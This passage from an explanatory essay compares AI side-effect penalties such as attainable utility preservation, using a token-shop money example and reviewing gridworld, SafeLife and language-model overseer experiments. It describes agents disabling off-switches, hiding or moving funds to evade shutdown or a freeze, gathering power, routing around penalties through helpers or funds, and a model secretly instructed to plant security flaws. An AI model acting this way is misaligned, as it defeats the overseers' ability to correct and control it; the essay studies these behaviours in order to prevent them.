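Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward may misrepresent what people want. A designer who trusts the reward completely can set λ to 0. Turner and colleagues use 0.67 by default in their experiments.

Suppose an agent in the token shop has 2 tokens and the shopkeeper offers it 2 more for sweeping the floor. The auxiliary goals are the loaf, the book, the ticket and the sunset. If the agent waits, its attainable values for these goals are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If it sweeps, they are all 1. Only the ticket's value changes, so the penalty is 1. Dividing this by the total after waiting, which is 3, gives 1/3, and with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.22 from its reward. If sweeping is its task and earns a reward of 1, it keeps 0.78, so it still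 sweeps.

### What the action is compared with

The formula compares acting now with waiting now. Designers could also use two other obvious baselines, and the choice matters a great deal for money because other people's actions often add or remove it.

The *starting-state baseline* compares the present with the situation when the agent was first switched on. This penalises changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An agent that looks after a shop's till would be penalised when customers put money in, and it could reduce the penalty by turning customers away. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, warn that side-effect penalties can encourage an agent to prevent all irreversible changes, including those other agents make.

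The *inaction baseline* compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This solves the problem with the till, since customers would have paid anyway, but it creates another. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that gets a reward for rescuing vases from disposal. If the robot had never acted, the vase would be gone, so the robot is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays intact. It may therefore rescue the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. The same could happen with a purse of 4 tokens that is about to fall into a river. If a penniless agent saves the purse, it can get the loaf, the book and the ticket, and it receives a penalty of 3, before scaling, at every step until it drops the purse back in.

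The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which AUP uses, is recalculated at every step as what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, so doing nothing is never penalized. Saving the purse incurs a penalty of 3 once. Keeping it adds no penalty, because the agent would also have it after waiting, but throwing it away would add another 3.

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline to an assumption about what keeps the world suitable for people's actual goals. The starting state goes with the assumption that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. Inaction goes with the assumption that processes already under way will arrange it well, and stepwise inaction with the assumption that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does. The last assumption seems the most realistic for money, since people reprice goods, replace lost cards and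 dispute charges after an agent acts.

Stepwise comparison has a drawback too, because it penalizes an agent for undoing its own changes. Suppose a penniless agent borrows 2 tokens to do a job, then repays them. Borrowing raises two goals and repaying lowers them again, so the agent receives a penalty of 2 each time, although it leaves everything as it found it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that people would want to discourage all offsetting of this kind. Returning a loan looks very different from destroying a rescued vase, but the formula penalizes both as a second change.

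Comparing a single step can also miss slow effects. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, so with γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Yet the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is just 1, because after waiting one step the agent could still disable it at the next. They solve this by simulating further ahead, comparing disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. Doing nothing throughout leads to shutdown within the simulated period, so the penalty is much larger.

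### Money the agent could have earned anyway

Looking further ahead doesn't help if an opportunity stays open. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to buy a boat for 100 tokens, and the agent can earn 1 token per step indefinitely. With γ at 0.996, the boat is worth 0.67 to an agent with no tokens, since it could earn enough to buy it in 100 steps. Working for one step instead of waiting brings the purchase forward by one step, which changes the Q-value by less than 0.004. Over 100 steps, the unscaled penalties add up to only about 0.33. If an agent with no way to earn money received the 100 tokens in a single payment, its penalty for the same goal would be nearly 1.

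AUP penalizes an agent only slightly for gaining money that it could already have earned. This follows from the definition of attainable utility, since an agent that can earn 100 tokens whenever it wants is already close to owning a boat. The small penalty is correct if the designer fears that the agent will become able to do much more than before. But if the worry is that an already able agent will fill its account and then spend everything at once, a cap on the balance is better protection.

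### Penalising only losses

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, penalises an agent only for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been by default. The Future of Life Institute explains why this measure has to consider every state. Some tasks require an irreversible action that makes the default outcome permanently unreachable. If the penalty covered only the loss of that outcome, the agent would then have no reason to avoid further irreversible actions. For example, if an agent starts with 4 tokens, can't earn any more and has to spend one, it loses the default outcome of still having 4, and throwing away the other 3 would add no penalty. Under relative reachability, in a world without chance, the penalty is the number of states cut off. If we describe states only by the number of tokens held, spending the first token cuts off one state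 and throwing away each further token cuts off one more, so the agent still has a reason to keep the rest.

Turner and colleagues show that relative reachability is a special case of their framework, in which the agent has one auxiliary goal for each state (to be in that state), the baseline is inaction, and the measure ignores any goal that becomes easier to achieve. AUP differs by allowing other kinds of goals, comparing at each step, and counting gains as well as losses. A designer could mix these choices, for example by applying the losses-only rule to the four shop goals.

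### Scoring events in the token shop

The next table scores seven events in three ways: by the change in cash, by the AUP penalty before scaling, and by the same penalty with gains left out. As before, later rewards count in full and the agent pursues one goal at a time. Each gain is a chance that disappears if the agent waits, and owning the book achieves the book goal.

| Event | Change in cash | AUP penalty | Losses only |
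|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from 0 to 2 tokens | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Goes from 2 to 4 tokens | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes from 4 to 6 tokens | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes from 0 to 2 tokens after the shop has closed | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Burns down the shop while holding 4 tokens | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Buys the book with its last 2 tokens | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles its 2 tokens and all prices | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the events have the same change in cash, but their AUP penalties range from 0 to 2. A formula that also used the agent's starting balance could separate the first three rows. It would still give the closed shop and the open shop the same score, because the agent goes from 0 to 2 tokens in both.

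The fire is the opposite case. It leaves the balance at 4, so a cash count shows no change, but the agent can't get the loaf, the book or the ticket afterward. If the agent buys the book, it loses only the chance to get the loaf, since it now has the book and could never afford the ticket. If it doubles both its tokens and all prices, it can buy exactly what it could before.

A penalty of 0 can be misleading. Going from 4 to 6 tokens scores 0 because no auxiliary goal costs more than 4. If the designer adds the goal of having both the loaf and the ticket, which costs 5, the penalty becomes 1. Doubling the prices scores 0 even though it hurts any other customer whose tokens don't double. An agent with no tokens and no way to get any could burn down the shop for a penalty of 0, because the measure uses the agent's options as a stand-in for everyone else's, and this agent had no use for the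 shop.

### What scaling does to the scores

Dividing by the total after doing nothing changes the picture. Suppose each of the following events would earn the agent a task reward of 1, and λ is 0.67:

| Event | Total after doing nothing | Penalty divided by total | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from 0 to 2 tokens | 1 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Goes from 2 to 4 tokens | 3 | 1/3 | 0.78 |
| Buys the book with its last 2 tokens | 3 | 1/3 | 0.78 |
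| Burns down the shop while holding 4 tokens | 4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |

The penalty exceeds the reward only in the first event. The penniless agent refuses the 2 tokens because they would triple the number of goals it can attain, from one to three. That is defensible, since 2 tokens make more difference to a poor agent than to a rich one. But the agent with 4 tokens would burn down the shop for a reward of 1, although the fire changes more goals than any other event in the table.

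No choice of λ fixes this, because λ must be above 4/3 to prevent the fire and below 1/2 to make gaining the first 2 tokens worthwhile.

If no auxiliary reward is negative, an agent can't lose more than the total it started with, so a pure loss has a ratio of at most 1, while the ratio for a gain has no upper limit. With λ at 0.67, no loss of options can outweigh a task reward of 1 by itself. In Turner and colleagues' test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary goal drops to 0 and the ratio reaches its limit of exactly 1. The agent is left with a net reward of 1 − λ, so it never finishes the task when λ is above 1.

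The penalty doesn't always have to outweigh the whole reward. If the agent can earn the same reward one step later without a fire, waiting reduces the reward by only 0.4% when γ is 0.996, and it avoids the 0.50 penalty. AUP is therefore most useful when a harmless way of doing the task exists and the agent has no other reason to choose it, and least reliable when the only way of doing the task is harmful.

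Scaling removes the effect of multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number, but not of multiplying only one of them. If the designer gives 10 points for the ticket and 1 for everything else, the ratio for going from 2 to 4 tokens is 10/3 instead of 1/3, and the agent refuses this gain too. Scaling also requires the total the agent can attain by waiting to be above 0, because the formula divides by it. Without the sunset on the list, a penniless agent's total would be 0.

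*Towards a New Impact Measure* scales the penalty differently. It defines one unit of impact as the effect of making one paperclip with a hypothetical device that uses a tiny amount of energy. The designer then gives the agent a budget of a set number of these units. The agent estimates the unit again at every step and keeps the smallest estimate above zero so far. If the estimate is ever zero, every action except doing nothing receives a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent can gain from any task.

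A fixed unit puts the shop events back in the expected order. If the reward is 1 and the designer subtracts 0.4 for each goal that changes, the agent with no tokens ends up with 0.2 for gaining its first 2, the agent with 2 tokens ends up with 0.6 for gaining 2 more, and the arsonist ends up with −0.2. This works because I have treated every goal in the shop as equally important, which a designer could rarely assume.

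### Why count gains at all?

Most people would be pleased if an agent became better able to do what they wanted, so a penalty on gains needs a justification. Turner and colleagues argue that people must remain able to change the agent's goal, and that an agent that avoids correction usually gains options by doing so. For example, if an agent predicts that waiting will lead to shutdown, it can attain more of its auxiliary goals by hiding somewhere in the factory than it could after being switched off. A measure that penalizes only losses would not penalize hiding.

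*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives the example of an agent that believes there is a 95% chance that a person will switch it off. The agent has three auxiliary goals, which it can achieve fully if it stays on and not at all otherwise. Its expected score on each goal is 0.05 if it does nothing and 1 if it disables the off-switch. The average change is 0.95, and dividing by an impact unit of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.9. The task's reward is at most 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Switching itself off would lower each expected score from 0.05 to 0, for a penalty of 0.1, so the agent has little reason to do that either.

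If the agent assigns a low probability to shutdown, the penalty for disabling the switch is smaller, but so is the expected gain in task reward. At a 0.1% chance of shutdown, the penalty is 0.002 and the gain is at most 0.001.

Similarly, suppose a bank is about to freeze an agent's account, which contains 4 tokens, and the agent moves them to another bank first. A measure that counts cash gives 0, because the amount is the same before and after. A losses-only measure also gives 0, because the agent can still reach every goal it could have reached by doing nothing. AUP gives 3, because the loaf, the book and the ticket would all have become unattainable after the freeze. If the freeze was a deliberate attempt to stop the agent, a designer would want to discourage this move.

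The essay counts both committing resources to one goal and gathering more of them as impact. Relative reachability accounts for committing resources but does little to discourage gathering them. The essay suggests that this measure could even strengthen an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown, since an agent that is switched off can't reach any of the states it could reach at the start.

### The dispute in 2018

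When the essay appeared, Victoria Krakovna, the lead researcher on relative reachability, commented that she thought counting gains was the biggest difference between the two measures and wasn't sure it was a good idea. She agreed that it works against the incentive to gather power, but worried that it could "cripple" an agent by pushing it towards worse solutions than safety requires. Her example was a button that shuts the agent down. If the button is a signal from a supervisor, the agent should leave it alone, but if it is just an obstacle in the environment, the agent should disable it. A rule that penalises gains treats both cases the same, so the agent needs more information about where the button came from.

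The token shop shows when her worry is serious. Suppose a penniless agent will receive a reward of 1 for getting a boat ticket, and somebody offers it 4 tokens for honest work. With the scaled formula and λ at 0.67, taking the wage incurs a penalty of 2.01, because three goals become attainable and the total beforehand was 1. Buying the ticket adds a penalty of 0.34, because the loaf and the book become unattainable again. The penalties exceed the reward, so the agent does nothing, although the plan harms nobody.

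The agent has better options in the same situation:

| How the agent gets the ticket | Total penalty | Reward left |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 4 tokens, then buys the ticket | 2.35 | −1.35 |
| Works in exchange for the ticket itself | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Receives 4 tokens from its designer, then buys the ticket | 0.34 | 0.66 |

In the second row, only the ticket goal changes. AUP therefore favours payment in kind over cash, just as, according to the essay, it would favour a narrow improvement to an algorithm over a widely useful one. In the third row, the 4 tokens arrive whatever the agent does, so they are part of the baseline and the agent is penalised only for spending them. A designer can avoid much of the problem Krakovna described by giving the agent a suitable budget at the start, which is also how spending mandates work. This doesn't help with tasks whose purpose is to make money.

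Payment in kind can also let an agent gain power to do its task while its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals barely changes. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Turner posts, imagined an agent that builds a powerful helper devoted to its task. The helper would switch to one of the auxiliary goals whenever the agent needed it to, so the agent's ability to pursue those goals would hardly change. An agent could similarly put a fortune in a fund that pays only for its task. A measure based on the auxiliary goals would show little change, but a count of the money under the agent's control would include the fund.

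Turner strongly disagreed that counting gains was the largest difference. He thought the important change was measuring what an agent can achieve instead of measuring the world, which removes the need to decide how far apart two states are. Shah wasn't persuaded that this change was so fundamental. He thought the same arguments about gathering and committing resources would apply to a version of relative reachability that penalised increases as well as decreases.

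Shah's main criticism was that an AUP agent might not do anything useful. He noted that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy almost all of Turner's conditions for a good impact measure, yet an agent with that penalty would never act. He also described how AUP could prevent nearly all action if almost anything the agent does makes people slightly more likely to switch it off. Each action would then slightly change all of the agent's attainable utilities, and if the impact budget is small, these changes may be enough to rule out every action.

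Turner answered that the more people approve of an action, the less it should change the chance of shutdown, and the smaller the penalty will be. He didn't yet know whether the measure would still be too restrictive. He had concentrated on ruling out bad actions and expected that relaxing the rules would not be too hard. He also noted that critics had only shown that AUP forbids certain methods, and that nobody had yet named a goal for which it forbids every low-impact method.

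Shah weakly expected one goal, designing a robot to care for elderly people, to fail this test. More generally, he suspected that no impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do useful work. He expected that relaxing AUP enough to permit interesting plans would also permit catastrophic ones. Turner thought it was far too early to conclude this about a method that one person had worked on for two months.

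Turner and Shah also interpret one of the essay's theorems differently. Under the theorem, an agent can't change its ability to pursue its own goal without changing its ability to pursue at least one other. Turner took this to mean that no complete plan can advance the agent's goal while leaving everything else alone, while Shah took it to mean that the penalty pushes the agent towards inaction. The theorem requires the auxiliary goals to include every goal a computer could evaluate. A commenter showed how easily such a large set satisfies the theorem, since one of its goals gives 1 to any history that begins with the chosen action and 0 to any that begins with doing nothing. Some goal like this can be found for any action, so the theorem is little help in judging whether the change matters. The theorem doesn't hold for the four shop goals alone, because an agent whose task is to collect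 tokens can go from 4 to 6 without any penalty.

The essay's advice is to start with a very small impact budget and increase it slowly until the agent becomes useful. *Towards a New Impact Measure* reports an objection that greedy people would abuse this procedure, and acknowledges having no better way to find the lowest workable level. Another difficulty, shown in the shop table, is that under the scaled formula, a designer who lowers λ from a high value permits the fire at λ = 4/3, long before permitting the penniless agent's first 2 tokens at λ = 1/2.

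Another commenter asked why, if the aim is not to hurt a set of goals, accidentally helping them is as bad as accidentally hurting them. The best answer seems to be that it often isn't, but a rule that ignores gains can't detect an agent escaping correction. Gains could still carry less weight than losses. A designer could set a penalty of 1 for each goal lost and 0.25 for each goal gained. In the scaled formula with λ at 0.67, the penniless agent would then keep 0.66 of its reward after taking 2 tokens. But the penalty for moving 4 tokens out of reach of a freeze would be only 0.50, so the agent would do it for a reward of 1. Penalizing honest earnings less also means penalizing evasion less, unless the measure distinguishes the two.

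Turner later moved towards penalising gains in particular. In a review of his own essay, he called power-seeking the worst part of goal-directed behaviour and suggested penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This requires no list of other goals and no knowledge of human values. A critic of this approach imagined an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory. The AI would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at its job, but not for accidentally letting a virus escape, because a pandemic wouldn't help it design more viruses.

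## What have tests of attainable-goal measures shown?

The arguments so far rest mostly on worked examples such as the token shop. Researchers have also built agents with these penalties and counted the agents' side effects, first on small grids and more recently with language models that write software. None of these tests measured how a payment changes what an agent could buy, so they are only indirect evidence about money.

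### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in *gridworlds*, simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. Each board has a tempting side effect. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing its task, and the experimenters secretly subtract 2 if the side effect happens. An agent that finishes the task with the side effect scores −1, worse than the 0 for doing nothing.

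The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, each giving every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. One version of AUP learned by trial and error over 6,000 short episodes, with γ at 0.996 and λ at 0.67. Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. A second version used the same learned values and a perfect model of the board, which let it compare outcomes nine steps ahead.

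| Board and side effect | No penalty | Learned AUP | AUP with lookahead | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options: pushes a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage: bumps into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction: disables its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Offset: rescues a vase, then puts it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
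| Interference: stops a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The learned version failed the off-switch test because it compared acting with waiting over only one step, which misses delayed effects like the one in this test. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but then the penalty for ending the episode outweighed the task reward, so it did not reach the goal on any board.

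On the Options board, five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues had reasoned that if success at different goals were unrelated, they would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Five sufficed because a random goal gives a separate reward to each combination of agent and crate positions. Once the crate is stuck, most of these combinations are out of reach, so the best attainable score falls for nearly any random goal.

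The discount factor, γ, also affected performance. When γ is low, each auxiliary goal depends mainly on the squares next to the agent, so an ordinary step changes the attainable values a lot and incurs a large penalty. Performance on the Options board was best when γ was about 0.996 and declined as γ approached 1, because the agent then needed more experience to learn the values.

The results support AUP's choice of baseline and its decision to count gains more than its use of attainable goals. A version of AUP that counted only losses failed the off-switch test. With a version that compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

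These boards had no money or trade. The crate was the closest thing to a resource, since its position mattered for many goals, but the agent couldn't exchange it for anything.

The hidden penalty also covered only one side effect per board, chosen by the experimenters. In 2022, Turner and colleagues designed a broader test for the Options and Damage boards. An agent acts for ten steps, and then the experimenters correct it by giving it a goal that played no part in its penalty. Its score is the reward it collected for that goal during the ten steps plus the most it can still collect afterwards. One set of these goals contained 1,000 random reward functions. Turner and colleagues present the results as support for their model of an agent that learns its goal late. These boards had no exchangeable resource either.

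### A larger and less predictable world

SafeLife is a test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. It has billions of states, while the earlier boards had dozens. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced it, concluded that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before they could work in such worlds.

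Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried this a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Their agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how far those patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

Learning a random goal over such detailed screens would have taken far too much practice. The researchers instead trained a neural network to compress each screen into a single number, and they used that number as the reward for just one auxiliary goal. The agent spent 100,000 steps collecting screens at random and 1 million learning how well it could do at the auxiliary goal. It then trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, or somewhat longer on one task. The table compares it with an agent that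 used the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the second and fourth tasks, this penalty led to fewer side effects than AUP but also less reward. Little else changed on those boards, so counting changed cells came close to measuring the side effects. But when new cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered around and usually earned nothing. The same trade-off applies to counting cash, which works well when the balance is what matters and little else changes it.

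It isn't clear why a single auxiliary goal worked. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable score for most goals, so a drop in any one of them can signal the damage. But four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, which surprised them because more goals had helped on the small boards. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped with training, since the agent sometimes learned its task faster than the one without a penalty, and preserving options doesn't obviously explain that.

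SafeLife has no money or trade, and the agents faced the same boards in testing as in training. In a separate set of runs, side effects tended to rise as the number of training boards grew, although every AUP setting still beat the agent without a penalty. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

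*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent earns a bonus for remaining able to complete an unknown second task. That task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

On its own, this bonus encourages meddling. If a diner is about to eat a dish of sushi, every future task involving the dish will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. The same bonus would favour collecting tokens, since a larger balance makes more states reachable. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing since the start. In a world without chance, if the agent needs *n* steps to reach a goal and the copy needs *n′*,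 the bonus for that goal is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$$

If the copy needs five steps, an agent that needs three or five gets the same bonus, while one that needs seven gets less. The bonus therefore penalizes losses relative to the copy without rewarding gains. In a world without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it doesn't discourage an agent from gathering money.

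The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, except on the sushi board, where it gives the number of times the agent interfered with the dish:

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without the copy, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
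| Future tasks with the copy, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with the copy, estimated | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row shows the weakness of protecting only one outcome. The agent loses its whole bonus when it collects the first coin, so it then wedges boxes against the walls to save time. With future tasks, the agent goes around the boxes because some later tasks may require moving them.

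The exact method avoided every side effect where it ran, but it could not run on a board with just three boxes and three coins. On that board, the estimated version, which used a small neural network, removed about 65% of the side effects. Krakovna and colleagues gave each agent the largest bonus that still let it do its task, so the results don't show what happens when nobody can tune the bonus in advance.

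Despite their name, the coins aren't money. The agent earns a reward for picking one up and can't buy anything with it.

### Language models as overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP's penalty to language-model agents. They replace its attainable utilities with scores from *overseers*, which can be smaller language models. A main agent proposes several actions and gives each one a usefulness score *U*. Each overseer *i* gives an action a score *q<sub>i</sub>*, and the method compares these scores with those of a cautious fallback action *a*<sub>0</sub>. It then picks the action with the highest value of

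$$U(a) - \lambda_t \sum_{i} \left| q_i(a) - q_i(a_0) \right|$$

The weight λ<sub>t</sub> changes after every decision. The designer sets a target rate of bad outcomes, α, and the method observes a loss ℓ<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Suppose α is 0.1 and the step size η is 0.3. A bad outcome raises λ by 0.27 and a good one lowers it by 0.03, so λ stays level overall if one decision in ten goes wrong. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks with time. If a weight of 3 is enough to make the agent always choose the fallback, and λ starts at 0, the excess after 300 decisions is at most 11/300, or about 3.7 percentage points. They assume that the fallback never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above 0.

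The main test used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote three fixes for each problem, with limits of 4, 8 and 12 turns using its software tools. The shortest attempt was the fallback. In half the cases, the experimenters secretly told the model to plant a security flaw in the longest one. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, then saw every fix alongside four random files from the project and rated how clean and safe it looked.

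The last column adds a comparison worked out from Overman and Bayati's figures. It shows the share of problems solved by a weighted coin flip between always using the longest attempt and always using the shortest, with the weight set to give the same rate of flawed fixes:

| Method | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved | Solved by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest attempt | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
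| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the longest attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of flawed fixes are close to their targets, largely because the rule for adjusting λ reacts to known failures. The number of problems the system solves at a given rate of flaws is a better test of the overseers, and by that measure they beat the coin flip by at most about one percentage point. But the coin flip needs to know the rate of planted flaws in advance. When Overman and Bayati raised that rate from 20% to 80% partway through another run with a 5% target, their method let through 6.1% during the period at 80%, compared with 18.2% for a system of majority votes with an adjustable threshold.

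They also tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations. Five overseers rated actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49, a drop within the variation between runs. The fallback in these games was the action with the fewest violations according to another call to a Claude model, so the method needed an existing way to recognise safe actions.

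These experiments keep the form of AUP's penalty but don't measure attainable goals, because the overseer rates how suspicious a fix looks rather than estimating what the agent could do afterwards. The penalty also uses an absolute value, so a fix that looks much cleaner than the fallback is penalized as much as one that looks much more dangerous.

A smaller experiment did use attainable utilities. An agent crossed a grid where the populations of eight species changed with the seasons, and each auxiliary goal was to avoid harming one species. Overman and Bayati compared a fixed weight, λ = 0.2, with their adjustable one at nearly equal rates of harm, 22.5% and 22.9% of steps. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, and the one with the fixed weight earned 62. When both were tested in the same winter scene, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33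 of 70 steps, although few animals were left. The agent with the adjustable weight explored nearly twice as many squares there but also did more harm.

A changing season is a little like a changing price level, because a weight that suits one period can be wrong for the next, but the agent couldn't buy or sell anything. In the software test, the experimenters fixed the number of turns for each attempt, so the agent couldn't save turns for later. In the adventure games, stealing counts as a violation, but none of the overseers estimated what a character could afford.

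Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run average and is less suitable for rare catastrophes. For a purchasing agent, a 5% target could mean 50 bad payments in 1,000. If every bad payment has a loss of 1, wasting $5 counts as much as emptying the account.

### Random goals in a detailed world

Random goals worked on small boards where each side effect removed a large share of the possible outcomes. An economy has far more details that an agent can change without anyone caring, and these details can hide a serious loss.

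Suppose a patient agent has enough tokens to end up with the loaf, the book, the ticket or the sunset. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, its average attainable score is 4/5. If the shop burns down, only the sunset remains and the average drops to 1/2, a loss of 0.3. If the agent can also arrange pebbles on the beach in 1,000 patterns, and the random goals treat each pattern as a different outcome, it has 4,000 possible end states before the fire and 1,000 after it. Its average attainable score then falls from 0.99975 to 0.99900, so the same fire produces a measured loss 400 times smaller. Drawing more random goals wouldn't fix this, because these scores are already averages over all possible goals.

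The compression used in SafeLife avoids goals about every tiny detail, but it keeps whatever helps reconstruct the screen. A bank balance may be only a few digits in one corner, so a network could easily drop it. Designers could instead choose purchases as the auxiliary goals, as in the token shop, but none of the experiments above included this.

### Estimating what an agent could attain

Even with a good list of goals, someone has to calculate how attainable each one is. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) notes that earlier work on side effects generally used simple gridworlds, where an agent can often store a value for every state in a table. Even a modest economy is too large for some of these methods. An economy with 1,000 possible balances, ten price levels for each of three goods, and a shop that is open or closed has 2 million states. Relative reachability compares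 every pair of states, so it needs 4 trillion values. AUP needs values only for its chosen goals, so the number of values grows much more slowly, but a single goal in SafeLife still took a million steps to learn.

Small errors in value estimates matter because the penalty is a difference between two estimates. In the earlier example of saving up for a boat, the goal was worth 0.67 and one step of paid work changed that value by less than 0.004. A 1% error in the estimate is about 0.007, which is larger than that change. Since AUP ignores the sign of each difference, errors in both directions add to the penalty for harmless actions.

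The version of AUP that passed the off-switch test also relied on a perfect model of its board. A model of an economy would have to predict how sellers, banks and competitors respond to a payment. Overman and Bayati avoid this calculation by asking language models for scores directly. An overseer could in principle estimate whether an agent could still afford the boat ticket after a payment, but Overman and Bayati didn't test whether language models can answer such questions accurately.

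### Training with a penalty

An agent that calculates the penalty before each move takes it into account by design. For the SafeLife agent, the penalty changed the reward during training, but the finished network didn't have to calculate it. The network may have learned to keep its options open, or only to avoid green patterns. Either would work well on the training boards, but only the first would help in a world where the valuable things look different.

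Turner later came to doubt that a reward function becomes a trained agent's goal. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues warn that speaking of reward this way can mislead, and they cite his argument that rewards are better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to reward in the past. If he is right, subtracting an impact penalty from the reward changes which computations training reinforces, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will care about low impact. An agent trained in a simulated shop with a penalty for gaining tokens might learn to refuse tokens but still accept gift cards. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and states that it offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

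Overman and Bayati's method avoids part of this problem because it applies the penalty to each choice after training, whatever the main agent has learned. But the penalty can stop a harmful payment only if at least one overseer scores the payment differently from the fallback. If none does, the penalty is 0 for any value of λ.

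## Whose options should count, the agent's or other people's?

Designers mostly care about what people can do, but AUP scores what the agent could do, partly because this is easier to estimate. An agent that plans already estimates how well it could do at a goal. To estimate this for a person, it would have to work out which parts of the world are people, what each of them can do and how they tend to behave, and a mistake there would spoil every later calculation.

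The substitution makes sense when the agent and the people around it need the same things. Turner gives the example of someone who builds a settlement and a rival who seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The rival can now use the land, and the builder mostly can't. Penalizing the rival's own gain would discourage the seizure without requiring any information about the builder.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

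Turner generalises this into the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which is that the best plan for an unaligned goal will usually cause a catastrophe, because gaining power helps with the goal. He defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. A goal is unaligned if the best way of pursuing it isn't always what people want.

The conjecture assumes that people who still control their future can usually make it go well, because with energy, time and competence they can replace most of what they lose. It also assumes that an agent would normally take control from people only because control helps with its own goal. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to hurt people, or one that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. He also leaves aside harm that builds up when many people use many such agents. In 2020 he gave the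 conjecture a 70% chance of being true.

If the conjecture is true, a designer could prevent most catastrophes by stopping agents from gaining power, without describing what people value. But the designer would still have to identify which actions bring power, and Tarsney points out that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The conjecture also doesn't cover losses too small to count as catastrophes, which include most losses involving money.

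### Pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it

Turner's remedy is to reward an agent for doing its task and penalise it for becoming more able to do it. He chose to track the task itself because a clever agent could get around a substitute. If the penalty tracked only the agent's ability to stay switched on, for example, the agent could build a machine that blocks it whenever it tries to stay on. It could then gain any amount of power to do its task while its measured ability to stay on barely changed.

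For a task with reward function *R*, the penalty for action *a* is

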